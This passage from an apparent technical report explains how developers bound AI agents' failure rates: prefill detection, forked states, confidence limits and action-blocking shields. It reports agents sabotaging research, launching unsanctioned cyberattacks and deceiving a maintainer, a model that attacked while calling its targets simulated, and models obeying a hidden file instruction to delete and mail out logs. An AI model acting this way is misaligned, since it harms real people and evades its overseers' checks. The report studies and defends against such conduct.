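A model may also detect that it did not write its own history. A prefill is text that testers insert as if the model had produced it, and Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise it *prefill awareness*. This is distinct from suspecting a test, because a model can take its task to be genuine and still detect that its earlier messages don't sound like its own.

To measure it without the complications of harmful content, the researchers wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers small independent video games or big-budget ones. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the opposite answer in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether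 it said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own.

This is the controlled test mentioned earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of insertions. With the most helpful prompting, its detection of altered reasoning rose to 95%. It also disowned 88% of transcripts of misbehaviour, but that test had no control group. A control group is needed because a model can disown nearly everything without detecting anything. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, disowned almost all the coding transcripts it saw, including most of its own successful ones.

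Models seldom volunteer what they notice. When researchers replaced one of a model's replies and simply told it to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the change, and they did so rarely. A tester who searched transcripts for such remarks would therefore greatly underestimate how often models notice replaced replies.

In a safety test, the conditional failure rate will most likely look too low, because the model declines to continue misconduct that it doesn't recognise as its own. In the earlier example, this made a true rate of 5% appear as 0.6%. A test with no failures is affected too. If the agent recognised 88% of 300 forks and never failed in those, only the other 36 would provide evidence about the failure rate. With no failures in those 36 either, the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 8%, compared with 1% if all 300 counted.

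The bias can also raise the measured failure rate, because an agent that believes its history is fictional may decide that nothing it does will hurt anyone. This effect can be strong. In Anthropic's edited forks, the internal research model never backed off once it had stated in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. A rate that is too high for this reason still gives a valid upper bound, though perhaps a useless one, so the developer of a safety case mainly has to rule out the downward bias.

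UK AISI measured prefill awareness in its own study and found it low in all four models. This gives some reassurance about the 7%, 4% and 3% figures, but a model can evidently move back towards its normal behaviour without being able to report that anyone has interfered. When Wang and colleagues altered Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 49% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not identify the text as foreign.

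Detection of the inserted text depended largely on its style, and resistance depended largely on whether it went against the model's preferences. Imitating the model's own writing made detection less likely, so testers can reduce detection by giving the writer transcripts from the tested model as examples. They cannot remove resistance in the same way, because a transcript of sabotage goes against the preferences of a model that would not sabotage anything, and the test is meant to create that conflict. The best available check is to find some states that the agent reached by itself and see whether it behaves the same when it inherits a similar history from another model.

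### States built by hand

A developer can also design states from scratch by listing features and combining them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes earlier research-sabotage scenarios that vary four features: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change or monitor the tested model itself, and whether the model works alone or with a user. A grid like this shows which combinations nobody has tested, and it can include a product that has no logs yet.

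The argument that deployment could produce the state must be based on the product's design, and must show that the state's features can occur together. The test must also create the listed state, which is less certain when a model simulates the scenario. In the case study, the evaluator sometimes turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to do pupils' homework for them. The tested models sometimes refused that task, but their refusals are little evidence of how they would behave in the intended state.

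Designers also decide how tempting a state is. In one of Anthropic's hand-built tests, Mythos Preview took over a half-finished task under time pressure, with no human available and no easy solution without side effects. Another model simulated the results of its commands. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. This result is encouraging, but a designer with a different idea of what would tempt the model might have found a much higher rate.

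A scenario is more plausibly reachable if it is based on a real incident. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI recreated the kind of security exercise in which agents had recently attacked real targets, but simulated every action. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the states resemble the incidents more closely than the released product.

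It is sensible for an upper bound to count attacks as failures even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because counting these runs can only raise the bound. One could object that a model which believes it is in a simulation has done nothing wrong by attacking simulated people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in replicas of UK AISI's July exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

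A more serious weakness of hand-built sets is that they contain only what their designers thought of. In the original July exercise, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The testers had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not anticipated that an agent would use it to deceive the maintainer of a software project. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules.

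Neither condition required an attacker or a rare fault. A list of everything the network let through would have included contact with strangers, whether or not anyone expected it. A check that each task had a permitted solution would have caught the faulty prompts, and UK AISI is now adding such checks.

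## Finding the worst state and bounding its failure rate

Once a developer has decided which states the bound must cover, they still have to find the state from which the agent fails most often and put an upper limit on the failure rate there. For one known state, the developer can set that limit by running enough forks. Finding the worst state is much harder, because a large set may always contain an untested state that is worse than every tested one.

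### Confidence limits for a single state

Suppose that *n* independent forks from one state all end without a failure. If the conditional failure rate is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer who uses this formula reports a limit below the true rate at most one time in 20. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. Meeting the running example's target of one failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. Accepting less confidence doesn't reduce the number of runs much. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% takes 45 clean episodes at 90% confidence and 59 at 95%.

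Any failure during the test raises the limit. The standard calculation is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to a model answering one fixed prompt. They use the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and therefore has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/*n* after a clean test. A safety case needs only the upper limit, so the one-sided version is enough:

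| Failures in *n* runs | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,051,000 |

The developer has to choose *n* before the test. Suppose a developer plans 300,000 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 474,000 runs, hoping to see no more. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass this two-stage test nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. A developer who wants the option of a second stage can divide the 5% between the two stages in advance.

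A safe agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent with a failure rate of one in 200,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, an agent's true rate has to be about one in 2.8 million.

A test without failures is most informative when a dangerous model would probably have failed it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that 520 trials without a failure hardly help to decide whether a model's failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If a test makes a dangerous model fail 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single run without a failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of those trials. This supports testing from chosen states, but only if dangerous and acceptable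 models behave differently there, since a state from which every model fails 90% of the time doesn't help to tell them apart.

### Checking that the restored state matches the original

The limit applies to the state the forks actually start from, which may differ from the state in the original run. Before relying on the limit, the developer should restore the saved state, repeat the agent's next actions from the original run, and compare the results. The replay checks described earlier compare command outputs and changed files, but the states can still differ when both match.

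In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They restored each state five times with the same random seed and let a fixed script, not a model, choose the actions. The five copies agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the original run had already used part of its sequence of random numbers, while the copies started the sequence again. Once they saved and restored the position in the sequence, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

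Comparing restored copies only with one another therefore misses any error they share. Comparing final results would also have missed this error, because the task ended the same way every time.

The forks that measure the failure rate need fresh random numbers. The formula for the limit assumes that the forks are independent, which they aren't if they all encounter the same tool failures at the same moments.

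In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original researchers' declared settings, 42 replays matched the printed output, the database changes and the final verdict. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised the number to 68. Most of the initial mismatches were harmless differences in the expiry times of login tokens. In four runs, however, the output and verdict matched but the phone app's database contained different data.

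A replay that passes all three checks can still be wrong in a way that affects later steps. In one case, an agent had logged in 20 times. One version of the replay gave it a different access token each time, and the other gave it the same token every time. When Liu and Lu added a logout at the end, the agent's first token stopped working in one version but not in the other. If the failure under study involves an agent using leftover access, forks from these two versions could have very different failure rates.

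Companies that run models on shared servers usually can't offer exact replay. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), their models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so a tester should report how often the replayed actions match. The developer can then check whether forks and original runs fail equally often. Each state has only one original continuation, so this comparison needs many states, and the developer must pick them without looking at what happened next. Near misses can't be used, because by definition none of their original runs failed.

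By the formula above, even 24 matches out of 24 are compatible with a mismatch rate of 12%, so small checks leave a lot of room for error. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) replayed 3,000 saved checkpoints of simulated robots, and every one reproduced the recorded movements exactly. They then switched off all random disturbances, so that they knew what each restored robot should do, and found that some robots were receiving different sensor images from those in the original run. They corrected the fault and repeated the affected forks.

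### Limits for a list of states

Suppose a safety case gives a separate upper limit for each of 100 states. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about five of them could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 100 are right, the developer divides the 5% equally among them and uses 0.0005 in place of 0.05:

$$1-0.0005^{1/n}\approx \frac{7.6}{n}.$$

The proof in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) adds up the individual chances of error, so it holds whether or not the errors are independent. For a failure rate limit of one in 100,000, each state now needs about 760,000 clean runs, or 76 million in total.

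A worst-state bound needs fewer runs because it makes only one claim, that no state on the list has a rate above the limit. If the claim is false, at least one state has a higher rate. The developer will accept the claim only if all the forks from that state are clean, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the results from the other 99 states. The ordinary limit of 3/*n* is therefore enough, and the total is 30 million runs. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) applies it to clinical trials in which a treatment must show a benefit under each of several ways of ranking outcomes. The stricter limit of 7.6/*n* is for a safety case that uses each state's limit separately, for instance by multiplying it by the probability of reaching that state.

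A longer list still makes the test harder to pass. To have a 90% chance of no failures in all 30 million runs, the agent would need a true failure rate of around one in 285 million in every state. In practice the developer would allow a few failures from each state and make up for them with more runs.

Pooling the runs from different states gives a much lower limit, but it applies to the mean failure rate over the list, not to the worst state. Suppose that 300 forks from each of the 100 states are all clean. Together, the 30,000 runs show that the mean failure rate is at most 0.01%, but the limit for the worst state is still 1%. For example, one state could fail 1% of the time and the other 99 never, which would give a mean of 0.01%.

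### What a search can show

Most sets of states are too large to list, so the developer has to search them. If a search finds a state from which five of 20 fresh forks fail, the 95% lower confidence limit on that state's failure rate is 10%. The worst rate in the set must be at least as high as that state's rate, so this result refutes a claimed bound of 5%. A search that finds nothing above 5% doesn't prove the bound, because an untried state might be worse.

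The average failure rate over tested states, such as the UK AISI study's 7% for continued sabotage, is also a lower bound on the worst state's failure rate, apart from sampling error.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the search for a failure *falsification*. They note that if testers can observe only a system's inputs and outputs, proving that it never fails may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that results can transfer unreliably from one search method to another, so an agent that withstands even an extensive search with one method may still fail under another.

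The same asymmetry appears within a single state when a tester searches for bad replies instead of sampling them. Nazeri and colleagues steer a model towards harmful replies to a fixed prompt, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the harmful replies they find. The total is a lower bound with no statistical uncertainty, because any harmful replies they missed can only add to it. Getting an upper bound this way is impractical because they would have to check almost every likely reply, and there are far too many to check.

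Random sampling of states provides a weaker guarantee. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) gives a formula for the number of random tests needed to detect a system that fails in more than a stated share of its possible conditions. This is the same formula used for clean runs, with states in place of runs. If 300 randomly chosen states are all acceptable, then with 95% confidence the tester's sampling method would choose an unacceptable state at most 1% of the time. The agent could still fail every time from those unacceptable states.

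### Ways to rule out a worse state

Testing every state works for small sets, but 20 on/off settings already have about a million combinations. At 300,000 runs each, the test would take about 300 billion runs. It would also be valid only if nothing besides those settings affected the agent, but an agent's whole history affects it.

A developer could test fewer states by assuming that similar states have similar failure rates. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contains a proof that uses this assumption. If a small change in the state changes the failure rate by at most a known small amount, the developer can divide the set into small regions, test one state in each, and add an allowance for the distance to the untested states. The difficulty is the number of regions, for which *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives an upper limit of (2*D*/*ε*)<sup>*d*</sup>, where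 *D* is the width of the set, *ε* is the greatest permitted distance to a tested state, and *d* is the number of quantities that describe a state.

Suppose each quantity runs from zero to one, and a change of *ε* in the state changes the failure rate by at most *ε*. For an allowance of one in 100,000, the formula gives up to 200,000 test points for one quantity and 40 billion for two quantities with a combined width of one.

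The assumption is also doubtful for language models. In the *History Anchors* experiment, a single added sentence almost completely reversed four models' choices. A developer who treated the histories with and without that sentence as neighbours and tested only the safe one would have reported a false bound.

A proof can cover every state without running the system. Like Bacci and Parker's method, however, it needs an exact description of the system, and Corso and colleagues say that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs. Engineers often simplify a complex system before applying formal proofs, and the proof then applies to the simplified version. With an agent, it is more realistic to prove properties of the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that checks permissions.

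### Why the worst result looks too bad

A tester who measures many states and reports the highest observed failure rate will usually overestimate that state's true rate. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 100 states, and the tester runs 20 forks from each. Each state will average one failure, but some will have more by chance, and the highest count among the 100 averages about four. The tester would then typically report a "worst state" with a failure rate of about 20%, four times the true rate.

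The same thing happens when people rank AI models by their test scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the 79.2% score shared by the two models tied for first place on a well-known programming test. They also split the tasks in each of 14 tests in half, chose the top model using one half, and scored it again on the other. Its two scores differed by 2.4 percentage points on average.

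A tester can correct for this in a similar way, by choosing the state with one set of forks and then measuring its failure rate with new ones. In the example, 200 new forks from the chosen state would produce about ten failures, giving an estimate of 5% and an upper limit of about 8%. Without this step, a reviewer might reject a valid bound of 10% because of the 20% result. The developer might also change the agent, test the same state again, see the measured rate fall to 5%, and wrongly credit the change for the drop.

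Selection has the opposite effect at the low end of the ranking, where Xu and colleagues find that scores tend to be too low. States with the fewest observed failures are therefore likely to be more dangerous than they look, and a developer who removes them from the set on that evidence errs on the unsafe side.

Fresh forks correct the estimate for the chosen state, but they don't show that the tester chose the worst state. If one of the 100 states had a true failure rate of 10% and the others 5%, the 10% state would have the highest count, with no ties, only about one time in 20. Neither set of forks provides information about states outside the 100.

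### The most likely path to failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely way a failure could happen, rather than for the highest conditional failure rate. Lee and colleagues developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters.

The simulator includes random disturbances, which might be gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and a model of how probable each one is. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives a score equal to the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability, and it receives a penalty if the simulation ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total score is the most probable one that ends in a failure.

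Lee and colleagues look for probable failures because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it. A search for the worst state would find this case, which is of little use to an engineer improving the car being tested.

The two searches can return different states. In the earlier example about which failures to fix first, a search for the highest conditional rate would return the state that agents enter once in a billion episodes. Adaptive stress testing would favour the state they enter once in 100, because an episode is more than 10,000 times as likely to fail through that state as through the rarer one. Its result therefore does not bound the failure rate from the worst state.

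The probability of the most likely path also isn't the failure rate. Suppose one path to failure has a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 variants of another each have a probability of one in 100 million. The search returns the single path, although the variants together are 100 times as likely. This problem is severe for language models, since an agent can express the same plan in an enormous number of ways. A tester would need to define paths by events, such as finding a password, rather than by exact wording.

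### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Even if nobody can find the worst state, it may be possible to predict how bad the worst one encountered in deployment will be. Jones and colleagues, cited earlier, try to do this. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that the model's reply shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This is the conditional failure rate of a state consisting of that single query. Their "worst-query risk" is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries drawn from a given distribution.

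To forecast it, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores

$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. As a simplified example, suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts a maximum probability of about 5% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

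Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the simpler method's in 72%. A 95% upper confidence limit should be too low in at most 5% of cases, so a safety case would need to add a large margin before using such a forecast as an upper limit.

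Most of these tests also used a substitute for the true elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that sampling enough replies to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed sentence. This misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled replies to 10,000 queries in total, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

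The expected value of the worst of *n* queries equals the average elicitation probability when *n* = 1 and approaches the highest value the distribution can produce as *n* grows. If one query in 100,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do, the average is 0.001% and the true worst case is 100%. The worst of 1,000 sampled queries would be zero about 99% of the time, and the worst of a million would almost certainly be 100%. The measured worst case therefore depends on how many queries the tester draws and on who or what writes them. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

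*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low when the test queries lack a rare kind of input that deployment contains, because the line is fitted to the highest test scores and none of those come from the missing kind. The paper also applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two small experiments.

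## Computing a bound that holds whatever the agent does

Searching for the worst state is hard because nobody can predict what a language model will do after an untested history. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the model out of the calculation. Ordinary software carries out the agent's actions, and a file system responds to a delete command the same way whichever model sent it. A developer who knows what each action can lead to can compute the highest probability of harm that any sequence of permitted actions could produce. This is an upper bound on the failure rate of any agent restricted to those actions.

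To compute a bound that holds whatever the agent does, the developer first describes the environment with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has the database password and whether the database still exists. Each combination of answers is an *abstract state*. The developer also sorts the agent's actions into types, one of which is stopping safely, and decides which types to permit in each abstract state. A filter called a *shield* blocks every other action before it takes effect.

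### The worst permitted action at each step

Write *V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) for the highest probability of harm within the next *k* actions, starting from abstract state *s*. This value is one if the harm has already happened and zero if the episode has stopped safely. In any other state it is zero when no actions remain, and otherwise

$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

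where *D*(*s*) is the set of permitted actions and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. For each permitted action, the formula averages the values of the states that might come next, and then it takes the largest of these averages.

Suppose an agent starts without the database password and can take three actions. Searching the files finds the password 10% of the time. With the password, the agent can ask an approver to delete the database, which works 20% of the time, and it can ask again after a refusal. It can instead run a script that deletes the database 30% of the time but otherwise sets off an alarm that stops the episode.

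| Actions left | No password | Has password | Database deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 3% | 44% | 100% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 55.2% | 100% |

With one action left, running the script is the most dangerous choice for an agent that has the password, so the value is 30%. With two left, asking first is more dangerous because the agent can still run the script after a refusal, so the value is 20% + 80% × 30% = 44%. Without the password, the value is 10% × 30% = 3% with two actions left and 10% × 44% + 90% × 3% = 7.1% with three.

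So no agent can delete the database in three actions more than 7.1% of the time. A per-step cap of 30% would give a bound of 66%, because it leaves out the need to find the password first. The bound falls to 5.4% if the shield blocks the script, and to zero if it also blocks the requests.

The bound covers agents that use their whole transcript, change their behaviour over time or choose at random. At each step, the agent's probability of causing harm is a weighted average of the probabilities for the permitted actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Bacci and Parker's method, described earlier, follows the action one particular network would take, so it needs the network. Assuming the worst permitted action removes that need, but the bound then also covers agents far more destructive than the real one.

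### Estimating the results of actions from logs

Developers rarely know the probabilities *P* exactly, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best plan may be very sensitive to errors in them. The usual remedy, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, is to use a set of plausible probabilities and let an imaginary opponent called nature pick the least favourable ones. A safety bound assumes that both the agent and nature are trying to cause harm, whereas in most applications the agent wants a reward and nature works against it.

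Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, apply this idea to the logs of AI agents. For each pair of an abstract state and an action, they count how often each result followed. They then consider every distribution whose total difference from the observed frequencies, added up over the possible results, is at most

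$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^m-2)\,R}{0.05}}.$$

Here *n* is the number of observations used, *m* is the number of possible results and *R* is the number of pairs whose results are uncertain. With 95% confidence, the true probabilities lie within this distance of the estimates for all pairs at once. At each step of the recursion, the calculation moves up to *ρ*/2 of probability from the safest results to the most dangerous ones. If *ρ* were 0.02 throughout the password example, the probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% would become 11%, 21% and 31%, and the bound would rise from 7.1% to 8.0%.

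The agent's choices determine how often each action appears in the logs, which complicates the statistics because the number of observations can depend on the results. For instance, an agent might repeat a call only until it fails. Baheri and Wei therefore fix *n* for each pair before they look at the data, and use exactly the first *n* results. If a pair has fewer than *n* observations, they allow any probabilities over its possible results. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) similarly lets each probability range from zero to one when an action has no data.

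The developer must supply the list of possible results for each action. The bound can be false if the list omits a possible result, while extra entries only loosen it. Logs alone cannot show that the list is complete, because even a large number of observations cannot prove that an unseen result is impossible (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Proving that requires outside knowledge, such as a minimum probability for every result that can occur.

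With 95% confidence over the draw of the logs, the resulting bound holds for every agent that the shield restricts. The developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the environment, interface, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm stay the same. The developer can also use the same logs to decide which actions to forbid, because the confidence statement covers every pair at once and therefore every possible shield. This coverage avoids the selection bias that affects the worst of many tested states.

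### A test with a known answer

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they could compute the true worst case. An agent has 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner without entering a harmful block of nine cells in the middle, and each move has a 16% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the worst agent enters the block almost every time.

A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes was certified to keep the probability of harm at or below 0.072. The exact worst-case probability was 0.009. An agent programmed to do as much harm as the shield allowed entered the block at a rate of 0.010 over 40,000 episodes, while the rates for a competent agent and a random one were 0.000 to three decimal places.

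The certified figure is eight times the exact one because it allows for errors in the estimates, and more data narrows the gap. For the same shield, the certified figure fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The researchers also drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a shield from each set. No shield's true worst case exceeded its certified bound, although a 95% guarantee would allow about five in every hundred to do so.

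### A hazard that was missing from the logs

The second environment was a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation and then change a production file. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in the protected directory, had permission to write, had confirmation, and had already issued a destructive command. The agent could cause harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out.

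Baheri and Wei built five shields from the logs of 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent never took either route. With each shield in place, a competent agent completed 99% of its tasks.

| How the shield treats the logs | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial agent | Share of state–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the estimates as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logging agent | 0 | 100% | 0% |
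| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian 95% limit | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses the worst case over the confidence set | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield assigned zero probability of harm to actions absent from the logs, so it certified zero risk and blocked no actions. The adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The second certificate was correct for the agent that generated the logs but did not cover any other agent.

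More logs from the same agent would not have helped. They average over the actions that agent takes, and if it never deletes a file and then sends data, they contain no information about what happens when another agent does. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), Khan, Saveski and Ugander describe this as a problem of identification, which means that many different answers fit the data, however much data there is. If the analyst knows only that an outcome lies between two limits, the worst case for an untried action is the worse limit, which for a probability of harm is one.

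The robust shield therefore treats an unseen action as harmful if harm is among its possible results, directly or through later actions. It can still permit unseen actions that don't lead to harm, so it forbade about four of the 96 pairs, while the shield based on counts forbade about 77. The hazard appeared in the developer's list of possible results but not in the logs. If the list had omitted it, the robust shield could have wrongly certified zero risk, as the first shield did.

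*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns from an agent's own episodes how the agent tends to move between abstract states, and steps in when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Its predictions can warn about the agent that produced the data, but they depend on how that agent usually behaves, so a new underlying model or an attacker can make them wrong.

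### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then placed the robust shield, without refitting it, between seven agents and the file system. One was the scripted agent, and the other six came from Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, in three sizes, each run at two randomness settings. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

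Without the shield, the agents' rates of harm ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, this result alone puts an upper bound of 2% on each agent's failure rate and 0.29% on the average across the seven agents, so it is much weaker evidence than the calculated bound. It is mainly useful as a check that the shield works when real models propose the actions.

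Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked one deletion in each attacked episode, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. A middle-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because the model had been giving itself access too early and went back for confirmation after the shield refused. The smallest model, in its less random setting, began every episode with a forbidden action and never completed the task.

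These models were far weaker than the best models of 2026, and could only reply with the name of one tool. The bound doesn't depend on an agent's ability, so it would still hold for a stronger model as long as the abstract states and action types were adequate. But many real agents can write arbitrary commands, and one command can delete a file, change its permissions and send a copy elsewhere. The developer would have to classify commands by every argument that affects safety, and a capable model might find a command that was misclassified.

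### Blocked actions and missing data

A shield that permits only stopping has a certified risk of zero, so a low bound is of little use without evidence that agents can still do their work. The grid shield forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged data instead of a number of observations fixed in advance.

Restricting an agent's actions can greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes. A bound computed over whole sequences of actions would count those routes, and the developer would have to block them too, which might leave no way to finish the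 task. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study.

What the system does after blocking an action also affects safety and task completion. In household tasks, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6% by stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%, but completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When they warned the agent instead, it was unsafe in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of tasks. A shield like the one in the file-system test can refuse an action and let the agent try another without weakening the bound, because only permitted actions take effect.

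The method also needs enough data on every permitted action that could contribute to harm. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had too few samples, their confidence sets were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety target. With the same samples, they could still build shields from point estimates, but those shields often missed the target. Pooling observations of actions that share a cause can reduce the data needed. For example, if a delete command misfires equally often in every directory, Schnitzer and colleagues would combine the counts instead of estimating each rate separately.

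Very low targets are hard to meet by estimating probabilities. With 100 uncertain pairs, two possible results for each, and 1,000 observations of each pair, the calculation can add 6.4 percentage points to the probability of the worse result, even if that result never occurred. Reducing this allowance to one in 100,000 would take about 41 billion observations of each pair. The confidence limits given earlier for clean runs are much tighter for unseen results, but would still require about 760,000 observations of each pair. For a target like the one in the running example, forbidding actions until harm is unreachable is therefore more practical than estimating a small probability of harm.

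### Facts that may leave something out

The recursion assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what follows depend only on the current facts and the next action. This assumption fails if the facts omit something relevant, such as a second copy of the password in the agent's notes. Safe and dangerous histories can then be grouped together, as they can under a coarse label.

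Baheri and Wei tested the assumption by checking whether the next abstract state also depended on the previous one. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs with enough data on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of seven pairs.

Logs can show that a set of facts is inadequate but not that it is complete, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a failed one. The test covers only actions that appear in the logs, and it misses any influence from further back than the previous state. Checking more of the history takes much more data. When the researchers added the previous action to the test, no pair on the grid had enough observations left. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes tests of the Markov property as searches for evidence against it.

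The environment must also respond the same way to every agent. A human approver who becomes less careful with a trusted model would violate this assumption. If an attacker can choose the result of an action, the developer can allow any probabilities over the listed results, but this again loosens the bound.

The shared causes described earlier can also make the errors of separate safeguards statistically dependent. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) take the worst case over the possible forms of this dependence instead of over the agent's actions.

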